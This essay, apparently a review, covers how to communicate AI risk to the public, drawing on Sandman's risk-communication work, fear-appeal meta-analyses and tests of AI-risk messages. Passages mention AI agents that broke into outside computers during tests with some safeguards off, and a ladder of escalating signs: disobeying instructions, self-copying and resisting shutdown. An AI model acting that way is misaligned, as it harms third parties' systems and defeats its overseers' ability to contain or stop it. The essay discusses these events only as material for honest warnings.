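The climate column applies the same argument to global warming and distinguishes three groups that campaigners often call deniers. Some people pretend to disagree because it suits them, some really disagree, and some can't bear to agree. Only the last group is in psychological denial. An AI researcher who has studied the arguments and thinks extinction very unlikely belongs in the second group, and treating that disagreement as denial would be insulting and useless. Psychological denial can also look like calm acceptance. Sandman recalls a friend who announced, a few days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, that he wasn't upset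 and that they would lead to a holocaust. An engineer who cheerfully predicts that AI will kill everyone and then goes back to work may also be in denial.

Sandman distinguishes apathy from denial by imagining passengers who happen to see *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's documentary about global warming, on a plane. Those who come away more concerned were apathetic, while those who recoil and start listing excuses were probably in or near denial. In 2009 he thought that denial was growing, but that apathy was still much more common and the film did more good than harm.

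### The evidence for denial

Hardly anyone had tested the claim when Sandman made it. He and Valenti acknowledged in 1986 that almost no one had studied how frightening messages affect people who are already very frightened, partly because such experiments would be unethical. In 2009 he still found little quantitative evidence for or against the importance of denial about climate change. Monique Mitchell Turner, a risk communication researcher, told him that his related idea, that too much guilt leads to denial, was an "interesting prediction" and would be "tough to study".

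Fiske's review is independent evidence, and it mostly supports apathy as the explanation. Most people reported that they seldom thought or worried about nuclear war. Fiske warned that researchers preoccupied with the subject might wrongly assume that everyone else shared their fear and had suppressed it.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, was close to the experiment Sandman imagined. If most Americans had been numb, the film and its publicity should have made them avoid the subject. Instead, they thought about nuclear war more for several weeks and were far less likely to say that they put it out of their minds. By Sandman's test, this suggests that most had been apathetic rather than numb. A minority may still have been frightened, since some people felt more hopeless afterwards and the most fearful may have refused to watch. The film had no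 measurable effect on views about nuclear policy.

Explaining inaction as denial also risks making the theory impossible to refute. Sandman noticed that endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, had nearly every outrage factor but never became a major public controversy. He concluded that people were too terrified to think about them. If silence can be evidence of unbearable outrage, no reaction could count against the model. It is tempting to explain the response to loss of control of AI the same way, because it scores high on the outrage factors but prompts little action. Denial is a poor explanation for the behaviour of a whole country. It is worth considering when a particular person becomes more dismissive as the warnings become more frightening, though that person may simply be unconvinced or dislike the speaker.

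Sandman thinks that apathetic people and people in denial both respond to credible actions, so when a communicator can't tell the two groups apart, a warning that includes such an action is safer than one that only alarms.

### The stages between hearing of a risk and acting on it

Apathy and denial explain why some people don't act, but others have decided to act and never got round to it. The Precaution Adoption Process Model, which the psychologist Neil Weinstein developed with Sandman's help, divides the route to action into seven stages (Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock, 2008, *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*). The table applies these stages to someone who might write to a member of Congress about AI safety.

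| Stage | Example | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaware | Has never heard that people might lose control of AI | News coverage |
| 2. Unengaged | Has heard of it, but never thought of writing | Friends who are making up their minds, or personal experience |
| 3. Undecided | Is wondering whether to write | Evidence that the danger is real and that letters work |
| 4. Decided not to act | Has considered writing and rejected the idea | Little, since people tend to dispute information that challenges a decision |
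| 5. Decided to act | Intends to write | An address, a draft and a reminder |
| 6. Acting | Sends a letter | The experience of having done it once |
| 7. Maintaining | Writes whenever a relevant bill comes up | Further reminders |

Stage 4 is a side branch, so people who act go straight from stage 3 to stage 5. People can also move back to earlier stages. Weinstein and colleagues suggest what influences each step, but researchers need to check these suggestions for each precaution.

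A poll that records only whether people have acted would group everyone in the first five stages together. In a 1986 survey of an area with high radon levels, half the respondents had never thought about testing their homes, although all of them knew what radon was. Many of the Americans who say they are concerned about AI may likewise never have thought about acting. To find out, pollsters would need to ask whether people have heard of a given action, whether they have taken it, and, if not, whether they have never thought about it, are undecided, or have decided for or against it.

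### The radon experiment

*Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (1998), by Weinstein, Sandman and two colleagues, tested whether people at different stages need different help. The researchers worked in Columbus, Ohio, where most homes had high radon levels. They sent homeowners a six-minute video of basic facts about radon, then kept in the study those who were undecided about testing or had decided to test but hadn't yet done so. They left out people who had decided against testing, because a short video was unlikely to change their minds.

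The researchers randomly assigned the remaining homeowners to four groups. One group got a five-minute video about the high risk in local homes. Another got a five-minute video on how to test, along with a form for ordering a kit, with prices from $7. A third got both videos and the form, and a control group got nothing more. Nine or ten weeks later, the researchers phoned the homeowners to ask whether they had ordered a test. The final sample was 1,897 people.

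| Stage at the start | No second video | Risk video | How-to video and form | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, ordered a test | 5.1% | 3.5% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
| Decided to test, ordered a test | 8.0% | 10.4% | 32.5% | 35.8% |

Among people who had already decided to test, practical help quadrupled the share who ordered a kit. Telling them more about the risk made no significant difference, whether or not they also got the practical help. The risk video did help undecided people make up their minds. Of those who saw it, 41.7% moved at least one stage closer to testing, compared with 18.8% of the control group. But hardly any of them ordered a test unless they also got the how-to video and form.

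The how-to video alone surprised the researchers by moving 36.4% of undecided people forward, perhaps because a test so cheap and simple seemed worth doing anyway. If 36.4% of undecided people decide to test, and 32.5% of people who have decided go on to order, then 0.364 × 0.325, or 11.8%, of the undecided should order. The actual figure was 10.1%. For people who got both videos, the same calculation gives 19.5%, and the actual figure was 18.7%. This is good support for the idea that people take two separate steps, although the undecided groups were small. The 3.5% who ordered after seeing only the risk video were five people out of 144.

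The researchers said they had not proved that distinct stages exist, or that giving people the two kinds of help in sequence works best. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the how-to video from that of the order form. The evidence from other precautions was mixed. Weinstein and colleagues report that a programme of leaflets and telephone counselling increased women's calcium intake, while a similar programme had no effect on exercise, which is harder to change. In 2008 they judged it too early for firm conclusions about the model.

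The main lesson for AI is that people who have already decided to help need a specific task and the means to do it, not more descriptions of the danger. But a homeowner who finds radon can fix the house, whereas one person's letter to Congress barely changes the chance of losing control of AI. A ready-made letter saves people the effort of writing but doesn't make sending it feel less futile, so it probably works best for those who already think that public pressure matters.

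The risk video told viewers that 73% of local homes had high radon levels, but they put the chance for their own home at only 54%. Americans similarly expect AI to do more harm to society than to themselves, so they may believe a warning about AI and still not think it applies to them.

### Matching the response to the cause

What people say is a clue to why they don't act, but the same remark can have several causes, and people sometimes give a polite excuse. So it helps to ask a follow-up question before choosing a response.

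| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| "I had no idea that had happened." | Ignorance | Supply the missing fact. |
| "They can always unplug it." | Misinformation | Grant that the belief is reasonable, then explain what is wrong with it. |
| "I suppose it's serious, but I have bills to pay." | Apathy | Connect the risk to something the person already cares about, and remind them of it. |
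| Becomes more dismissive as the warnings become more frightening | Possibly denial | Stop adding alarm, accept that the subject is frightening, and offer something manageable to do. |
| "Nothing I do will matter." | Futility | Offer a choice of actions that have some evidence behind them, without exaggerating what they achieve. |
| "That's a job for the government." | No sense of responsibility | Ask for one thing that suits the person's role, such as a question to a candidate. |
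| "That's science fiction." | The danger seems too unlikely | Start with a smaller disaster that more experts expect. |
| "A pause would hand the lead to China." | Outrage at the precaution | Discuss the precaution, and consider changing it. |
| "I keep meaning to write." | Decided to act, but has not started | Provide the address, a draft and a date. |
| Gives a considered argument that the risk is tiny | Disagreement | Discuss the evidence, and allow that the person may be right. |

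## Writing a warning about AI risk

Sandman's *Watch Out!* (2007) is a primer on how to warn people who ignore a danger simply because they have never thought it worth worrying about. He wrote its twenty principles for workplace safety specialists and did not arrange them as steps, but someone drafting a warning about AI can apply most of them by considering the reader first and then writing the text.

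### From the reader to the text

The writer has to decide who should do what. "Raise awareness of AI risk" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the message had worked. "Get people who are already uneasy about AI to write to their member of Congress" is a usable goal. The writer can then leave out arguments that AI could be dangerous, since uneasy people don't need convincing. Some warnings should wait, because people can take only so many precautions. If a possible crisis deserves less of their attention than their existing worries do, Sandman suggests telling them where to find information in an emergency and saving the rest until an emergency looks close.

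Peter Sandman describes persuasion as finding a need people already feel, reminding them of it, and offering a way to satisfy it. Creating a new need is much harder. Safety is the obvious need to appeal to, but people can also feel safe by deciding there is nothing to worry about, so he looks for others. Workers who resisted hard hats as protection accepted them as a sign of courage and of belonging to the group. Parents already want to know what a chatbot is telling their child, and employees already want a say in how their employer uses AI. These needs lead more naturally to school rules and workplace agreements than to control of the most capable systems, so a campaigner who appeals to them in support of such control has to show an honest connection between the two.

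The message should be short and make one point, because apathetic people won't give it much time. Sandman has in mind an eight-second quote on the television news or a one-page flyer. People can follow more when they have a reason to. In a column on why people learn about risk, Sandman (2012) recalls classmates who found Dickens impenetrable but waded through dense articles on adjusting spark plugs because they wanted to win Saturday's race. He thinks the most powerful reason to learn something is a decision that depends on it. A warning about AI will probably get more attention just before a vote on an AI bill, or while a school is choosing an AI tutor, than in an ordinary week. The writer should have a longer version ready for anyone who becomes interested.

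Sandman compares warning people without frightening them to writing a novel without the letter e. He says fear should be in proportion to the risk, but also that the best level of fear is whatever gets people to take appropriate precautions. These standards can conflict. A safety manager can test how much fear gets workers to wear goggles, but no test can show how much fear is in proportion to the risk of losing control of AI. If a more frightening leaflet brings in more letters to Congress, that isn't evidence that its readers' fear matches the risk. A campaigner who wants to keep fear in proportion has to choose an estimate of the hazard, say whose it is, and try to cause no more fear than that estimate justifies, even if more fear would work better.

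Fear gives people a reason to act, but Sandman points out that being able to act also gives them a reason to let themselves be afraid, and makes the fear easier to bear. Campaigners can therefore make a message more frightening when they can offer people more to do. He considers it unkind as well as ineffective to frighten people when there is nothing they can do.

It is best to offer people a choice of precautions, because they stick more firmly to one they have picked themselves. Peter Sandman would put an easier option beside the recommended one, for people who think the campaign is overreacting, and a more demanding one for people who think it isn't doing enough. The easy option has to be worth doing for its own sake, and people should know there is more to do afterwards, or they may feel they have already done their share. It also helps to admit that the request is a burden.

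Then the writer should test the draft. Experts know and care too much about their subject to judge what will interest other people. Sandman thinks even a focus group of one's mother, a neighbour and a bus driver is better than intuition. For an AI warning, the testers should say in their own words what happened, how likely a catastrophe is and what they might do next. If they think extinction is certain, the writer needs to change the draft, even if they are eager to act.

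### What research on fear appeals has found

The communication researcher Kim Witte reached a similar view of fear and action in her Extended Parallel Process Model, published in 1992. The model describes how people respond to a fear appeal, a message that tries to frighten them into taking a precaution. They first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. Otherwise, they become afraid and consider whether the precaution works (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If they believe both, they try to control the danger. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message.

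Several meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, have tested parts of this. They usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.3 means the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 62% of those who saw a milder message or none.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong appeals changed behaviour most when combined with high efficacy and produced the most defensive reactions when efficacy was low. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 27,372 people. They also found that fear appeals worked better with statements about efficacy, but the appeals still worked without them, and in no circumstances did they backfire. Appeals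 that recommended a one-time action were also more effective.

The newest of these reviews, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and separated the two kinds of efficacy. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included a statement that the precaution works, but telling people they were able to take it made no difference.

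| Review | Messages | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Saying the precaution works | 0.34 on intentions, 0.26 on behaviour |
| Witte and Allen | Saying people can do it | 0.35 on intentions, 0.25 on behaviour |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | All fear appeals | 0.29 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeals with an efficacy statement | 0.43 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | All fear appeals | 0.31 |
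| Bigsby and Albarracín | With and without saying the precaution works | 0.35 and 0.18 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | With and without saying people can do it | 0.29 and 0.31 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Fear appeals about the environment or society | 0.06 |

Sandman overstated the research evidence on fear when he called it "unequivocal" in 2007. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing dispute in which critics argue that fear appeals provoke defensiveness and work only in very rare cases. Most experiments also measure what people say they intend to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects, but only one study measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. It is also unclear whether fear itself persuades people,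 because only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed included a direct measure of fear.

The effect of 0.06 for messages about the environment and society is worrying for anyone writing about AI, because in that category, as with AI, one person's precautions often cannot remove the danger. But that figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and fear appeals about dental hygiene did little better, at 0.10, even though brushing plainly works. About 80% of the messages Bigsby and Albarracín studied concerned health, so the overall average is not a reasonable expectation for an AI campaign.

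### When people cannot protect themselves

A person who fears tetanus can get vaccinated, but a household has no comparable protection against loss of control over AI. A warning about it therefore lacks the element that the 2022 review found most useful. Campaign groups that want governments to restrict the most powerful AI, such as PauseAI and ControlAI, mostly offer political action instead, such as writing to legislators, signing petitions and protesting, though many people doubt that any of this works.

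A writer can't honestly promise that writing to a legislator will help, but can give reasons to think it might. Thousands of letters, for instance, may show a legislator that voters care. The writer should name any similar campaign that succeeded and explain how the proposed rule would reduce the danger. The rule also has to address the incident described in the warning. A rule that requires testing a finished product before its release, for example, would not stop an agent from breaking into other computers during the test.

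Some audiences can do more about the risk than others. An engineer who runs tests at an AI company can improve their containment, and a manager who buys AI agents can limit which systems the agents may access. Writing to a few hundred such people may achieve more than a leaflet for everyone, and the writer can truthfully tell them that the precautions work.

Sandman thinks even symbolic precautions are better than none, but in a 2018 column on false security he warned against overselling precautions, because every precaution implies that people are safer than before and may make other measures seem unnecessary. If a leaflet about losing control of AI offered an easy precaution, such as a family password against voice fraud, it would reassure people about a danger the password does nothing to reduce.

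Political remedies also have drawbacks, such as slower access to useful AI, and people dislike accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible one. Sandman (2004), in *Worst Case Scenarios*, cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that most people would rather take a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 than pay $100 for certain. This preference weakens when the possible loss is enormous, so he expects a terrible scenario to motivate people better than a moderate one. That is hard to reconcile with his later guess that it is easier to get people worried about a pandemic that kills millions than one that kills billions. A campaigner deciding whether to warn about extinction or a smaller disaster should test both warnings.

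### Keeping an alarming message honest

Campaigners have little to discourage them from exaggerating. Sandman observes that people tolerate exaggeration from activists as they tolerate smoke alarms that go off too often, because a missed fire is so much worse than a false alarm. Good intentions also make exaggeration easier to justify. Sandman (2021) argues that misleading people into a wise choice does not feel like misleading them, so his public health and environmentalist clients were typically less honest than his corporate ones. People who believe that AI may kill everybody have an unusually good excuse for exaggerating.

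Sandman would let people who warn about AI describe the worst case as vividly as they like, provided they are equally plain about how unlikely it is and how unsure they are. Being vivid takes ordinary words. When health agencies warned of a bird flu "pandemic" in 2004, he suspected that many people did not realise the word could mean millions of deaths. The term "existential risk" probably leaves many readers just as unmoved.

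Being plain about probability also protects the campaign. People feel misled when someone confidently predicts a disaster that never comes, as US intelligence agencies discovered when nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If a campaigner says only that a catastrophe is possible and would be terrible, ten years without one will not prove the campaigner wrong. But readers have no way to judge a warning that no event could count against. A campaigner can partly fix this by saying in advance what would make the danger seem greater or smaller.

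Uncertainty also has to be as prominent as the claim it qualifies. *Misoversimplification* (Sandman, 2012) describes an American television advertisement that said up to 80% of infants with whooping cough catch it from relatives. Small type on the screen added "when a source was identified". In the underlying study, researchers could not identify the source for 22% to 52% of the infants. Hardly any viewer would have learned from the small type that the 80% left out so many cases.

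A short message can't include every fact, so the writer needs a way to decide which ones must stay. Sandman borrows a standard from Warren Weaver, a pioneer of communication theory, who proposed in 1958 that a simplified statement should bring its audience closer to the truth without blocking their later progress. To apply it, the writer can imagine a reader learning a missing fact from an opponent, and has to include that fact if the reader would feel deceived.

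The World Health Organization did not meet this standard in 2012, when it wrote that bird flu killed about 60% of the people it infected. The figure covered only laboratory-confirmed cases. People with mild infections were seldom tested, so the real death rate was probably lower, and experts were arguing about how much lower. Sandman thought that anyone who later discovered the argument might wrongly conclude that bird flu was not dangerous. Three sentences explaining the number would have prevented that mistake without making the disease sound harmless.

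### Using an incident as a teachable moment

Apathetic people occasionally pay attention, often because an accident has put the subject in the news. Sandman calls this a teachable moment and advises campaigners to spend the quiet periods preparing for the next one. Some people may overreact at first, but he regards this as a useful rehearsal and says it soon passes.

Whether a warning can honestly make use of an incident depends on whether the incident is part of a larger problem. Sandman (2019), in *Dishonest E-Cig Warnings and the Ethics of Health Scares*, suggests asking how many similar cases people may have missed, whether the problem could grow, and how big it could get. When the answers are unclear, he would take the risk seriously, because officials were too slow to act on the first signs of AIDS. When a problem is almost certain to stay small, he thinks officials have a moral duty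 to say so.

A campaigner can show where an incident fits by describing a ladder of warning signs, as Sandman proposed for bird flu. For AI agents, the rungs might be disobeying instructions in a test, breaking into outside systems, copying themselves to computers their developers don't control, and resisting every attempt to shut them down. The campaigner would say which rung the latest incident reached and admit that nobody knows whether AI agents will reach the next one.

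### The vaping outbreak of 2019

In 2019 Americans who vaped began arriving in hospital with severe lung injuries. *Media Reports and Knowledge of e-Cigarette or Vaping Use-Associated Lung Injury* (Wang, Ayers and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,807 admissions and 68 deaths by February 2020. The main cause was vitamin E acetate, which illicit sellers were adding to cannabis (THC) vapes. New York State and the US Food and Drug Administration reported finding it in early September. But the advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, covered all vaping. On 9 September, WNYC's *The CDC Says Stop Vaping* (2019) reported that the agency wanted people to stop vaping until officials understood the disease.

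Two days later, in an email to a journalist, Sandman accused the CDC of using the outbreak to score points in its long campaign against ordinary e-cigarettes. Only a few hundred of the millions who vaped had fallen ill, and the evidence already pointed to black-market THC. He feared that a teenager addicted to nicotine might obey the CDC and switch to cigarettes, which he believed were at least ten times as harmful, or ignore it and keep using bootleg THC. He did not object to using the outbreak as a teachable moment. Officials could have said it was "tiny and likely to stay tiny", then given the reasons not to vape that they considered more important.

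Many people drew the wrong conclusion. Among the California pupils in Wang and colleagues' survey who had heard of the outbreak, 55% blamed nicotine and 11% blamed marijuana. *Association of the US Outbreak of Vaping-Associated Lung Injury With Perceived Harm* reports that the share of smokers in England who thought e-cigarettes were more harmful than cigarettes rose from 12.7% before the outbreak to 17.2% after it. These figures cannot separate the CDC's influence from the press's, and about 44% of the news reports on the outbreak never mentioned cannabis.

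The CDC had a better defence than Sandman allowed. *Characteristics of a Nationwide Outbreak* (Krishnasamy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020), a paper by CDC researchers, reported that 82% of the patients who gave information had used THC, but 14% said they had used only nicotine. Some of the 14% may have been mistaken or hiding their drug use, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. By then the agency had narrowed its advice to THC products and was telling adults who had switched to vaping not to go back to cigarettes. Sandman's charge of deliberate distortion is unproven, because he inferred the officials' motives from what they stressed and had been criticising their statements about vaping since 2015. His complaint about the early advice is stronger. The CDC could have named THC products as the suspected cause much sooner while admitting that it might be wrong, as officials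 investigating food poisoning regularly do when they suspect a particular food.

Teenage vaping fell after the outbreak, though school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic may also have contributed. Someone who thinks all vaping is harmful might therefore excuse the confusion. Sandman says that if he shared that view, he would be ambivalent but would still disapprove of the confusion.

AI campaigners will face the same temptation. Someone who opposes AI because of layoffs may want to use a break-in by AI agents to support the cause. That is fair if they say that the break-in is a separate problem and that layoffs are their main concern, but misleading if readers conclude that better security would save their jobs.

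### Correcting a draft line by line

Suppose a campaign group writes to voters after the disclosures of July 2026. It wants people who are already uneasy about AI to ask Congress for security standards for testing AI agents. The left column below contains a misleading message, and the right column corrects it.

| Misleading line | Problem | Corrected line |
|---|---|---|
| "AI has escaped human control." | Agents got out of the places meant to confine them, but people did not permanently lose the ability to stop them. | "In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody permanently lost control of the agents." |
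| "They smashed through every safeguard." | People had disabled some of the safeguards. A reader who learns this from a critic may stop believing the rest. | "Nobody asked for the break-ins, though people had switched off some of the safeguards." |
| "This is only the beginning." | It states a guess as a fact. | "We don't know whether these were isolated failures or early signs of something worse. An agent that nobody could shut down would worry us far more." |
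| "Experts say there is a 20% chance that AI will kill us all." | The figure comes only from the worried side of one project, runs to 2100, and includes disasters that people might survive. | "In one project, worried forecasters put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Sceptics said about one in 800." |
| "Only you can stop it." | It exaggerates what one person can do and doesn't explain how. | "One letter won't make AI safe. But security standards for these tests could make break-ins less likely, and Congress needs to know that voters want them." |
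| "Sign our petition and keep your family safe." | It promises protection that a petition can't provide, and offers no choice. | "Please write to your member of Congress. If you have only a minute, sign our petition. If you can do more, ask for a meeting." |

The corrected message is still alarming. It includes a real intrusion, the 20% and a call to action. But it is several times longer than the original, which is a problem when readers are barely paying attention. For a short advertisement, the group could cut it to: "This summer, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, with some safeguards switched off. Nobody knows whether worse is coming. Ask Congress for security standards." This version can omit the forecasts because it makes no claim about how likely a catastrophe is. It still has to mention that some safeguards were off, because readers who found out later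 would have reason to feel deceived.

Before sending either version, the group should ask some uneasy voters to read it and then describe it from memory. If most of them remember "experts say 20%" and forget the sceptics, the line is misleading even though every word is accurate. The writer could put the lower figure first, or drop both figures and say that forecasters disagree enormously, then test the message again.

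## What tests of AI risk messages have found

A campaign group can learn from a few uneasy voters that its draft is misleading, but it needs an experiment to learn whether the message would change what thousands of people think or do. There are few good experiments on AI risk messages. Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction at all or to start with harms nearer to people's daily lives, such as lost jobs and children's attachment to chatbots.

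### Extinction or everyday harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for emphasising everyday harms in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that three years of prominent warnings about extinction produced no mass movement, and that campaigners should begin with what people already worry about. They work for the Seismic Foundation (which campaigns on AI), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank). They want to reduce catastrophic risks, so they have no obvious motive to play them down, but they have a professional interest in the idea that better messages can mobilise people.

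In a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, researchers tested 18 short messages they had written, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and did badly in nearly every demographic group, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

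This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them works. Each comparison forces a choice, so a person who picks a message about jobs over one about extinction may still find both alarming. To learn whether the extinction messages had any effect, the researchers would have needed a control group that read none of them.

Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Different extinction messages might have scored better or worse.

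Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything, so it did not test whether the winning theme, jobs, would move people to act. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt that it would. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore get people's attention without persuading many of them to write to Congress.

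Much of the rest of the paper is argument. Trippenbach and colleagues expect talk of extinction to fail for three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. In one footnote, they go much further and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message.

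The film *The Day After* made Americans think more about nuclear war, which does not fit that suggestion well. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it implies that people can face the thought of annihilation when they can picture it. The problem with AI would then be that the danger is abstract, and a writer can make it more concrete.

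They also use Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the prominent extinction statements of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But searches follow the news, and the authors call the measure volatile.

Events have since weakened their claim that extinction warnings don't spread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg attributes the post's reach mostly to timing, because by September 2026 a backlash against data centres had given people a grievance they could connect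 to the warning. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

It is also weak evidence of persuasion, since people can look at a post and scroll on. Concern seems to have risen over a longer period, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Trippenbach and colleagues had reasonable grounds for writing in 2025 that concern was stagnating, but this is no longer true of liberals.

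Other message tests tend to favour warnings about everyday harms. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thinks fears of AI are overblown, describes a large British study. By his account, which gives no figures, messages about extinction largely failed, while messages about AI in warfare and AI's damage to the environment did better. *UK Compass*, a report on British voters, describes a dial test, in which people rate a message moment by moment as they listen. The most persuasive of five policy messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. An extinction warning can include all four, so the result is as relevant to how to build a message as to which danger to choose.

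A campaigner who has only one sentence to say to a stranger should probably mention jobs or children. Whether this helps to prevent a loss of control over AI is much less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and teenagers will lead to safety testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also be useful against larger dangers. They admit that it might lead only to age limits. The strategy depends on people who join a campaign because of their children going on to support controls on the most capable systems, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

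### A Harvard audience before and after

A campaigner has far more time to make a case at a public lecture than with a stranger who has ten seconds to spare. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who put counterarguments to him, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after.

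Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The change in the median exaggerates the shift because people chose among seven ranges, and those in the middle were 20 points wide, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer.

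| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are also presumably willing to think about the subject, so the result from such an unusual audience can't show how the public would react. But it counts against the idea that talk of extinction always makes people recoil.

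The lack of a control group matters more, because people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will probably kill everyone can guess which answer he would like when they see the same question again. Anonymity reduces the pressure to give that answer but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares recognise this, and they could have partly addressed it by allocating seats by lottery and surveying the people who lost. A second survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

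The authors interpret the shift as belief updating, meaning that people revised their opinions in response to what they had learned. Their evidence is that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, though the correlation was fairly weak (0.29). But the speaker was one of the two authors, and a fluent speaker can make people more confident even if they haven't understood the argument, so their confidence alone doesn't show whether they understood it.

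The table shows that newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards, the less people had known beforehand, the higher their estimates tended to be. This is troubling because, if the evening had simply informed people, one might expect newcomers to move towards those who already knew the arguments, not away from them. It is weak evidence at most, since there were only ten experts, all self-described. Newcomers also had the most to learn, so it is natural that they moved furthest.

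*Paper Summary* describes an earlier study that surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after they saw news articles or videos about extinction from AI. The articles and videos raised awareness of the danger, especially among women and graduates, but didn't increase support for military involvement in AI development. The study has the same main weakness as the Harvard survey, because it compared people's answers with their own earlier answers and not with those of a group that saw something else.

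### Explaining how a risk arises

Many risk communicators believe that people respond better to a warning when they understand what causes the danger. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this for a more modest danger, bad health advice from chatbots. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the usual small-print disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The other four worked through cards that described particular risks, each with an example of a conversation that went wrong. The researchers varied whether the cards covered the risks of AI in general or of AI in health, and whether extra cards explained why these systems make such errors, for instance because they generate text by probability and often can't trace a claim to its source.

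The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered it more than general ones did, even though both kinds used medical examples. The explanations added little. Their effect was about half the size of the cards' overall effect and was not quite statistically significant.

Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but this did not happen. In their written comments, many participants said they would now be careful and check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some learned the wrong lesson, including one who saw an example about privacy and concluded that an AI could pull up a real patient's medical records.

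People who had scored lowest on two questions about how AI works initially trusted it most, and the cards brought their trust closer to everyone else's. Encouragingly, this suggests that the warnings corrected overconfidence and did not simply frighten everybody. But the researchers did not measure whether participants made better decisions. The comparison group saw no cards, so some of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about what can go wrong.

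Warnings about loss of control still need to explain how the harm would happen. People already understand how bad medical advice could hurt them, so explaining the mechanism adds detail to a danger they accept. But few people can say how a computer program would cause human extinction, and without some explanation they have little reason to believe it. A lesson that applies more widely is that a warning can leave people less trusting and no better at deciding what to do.

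### Whether one worry displaces another

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. A general theory of Sandman's would support this criticism. In *The Law of Conservation of Outrage* (The Synergist, 2011), he argues that each person's capacity for outrage depends on temperament, stays about the same from year to year, and is normally in full use. On this view, a communicator can make people more upset about one risk only by making them less upset about something else.

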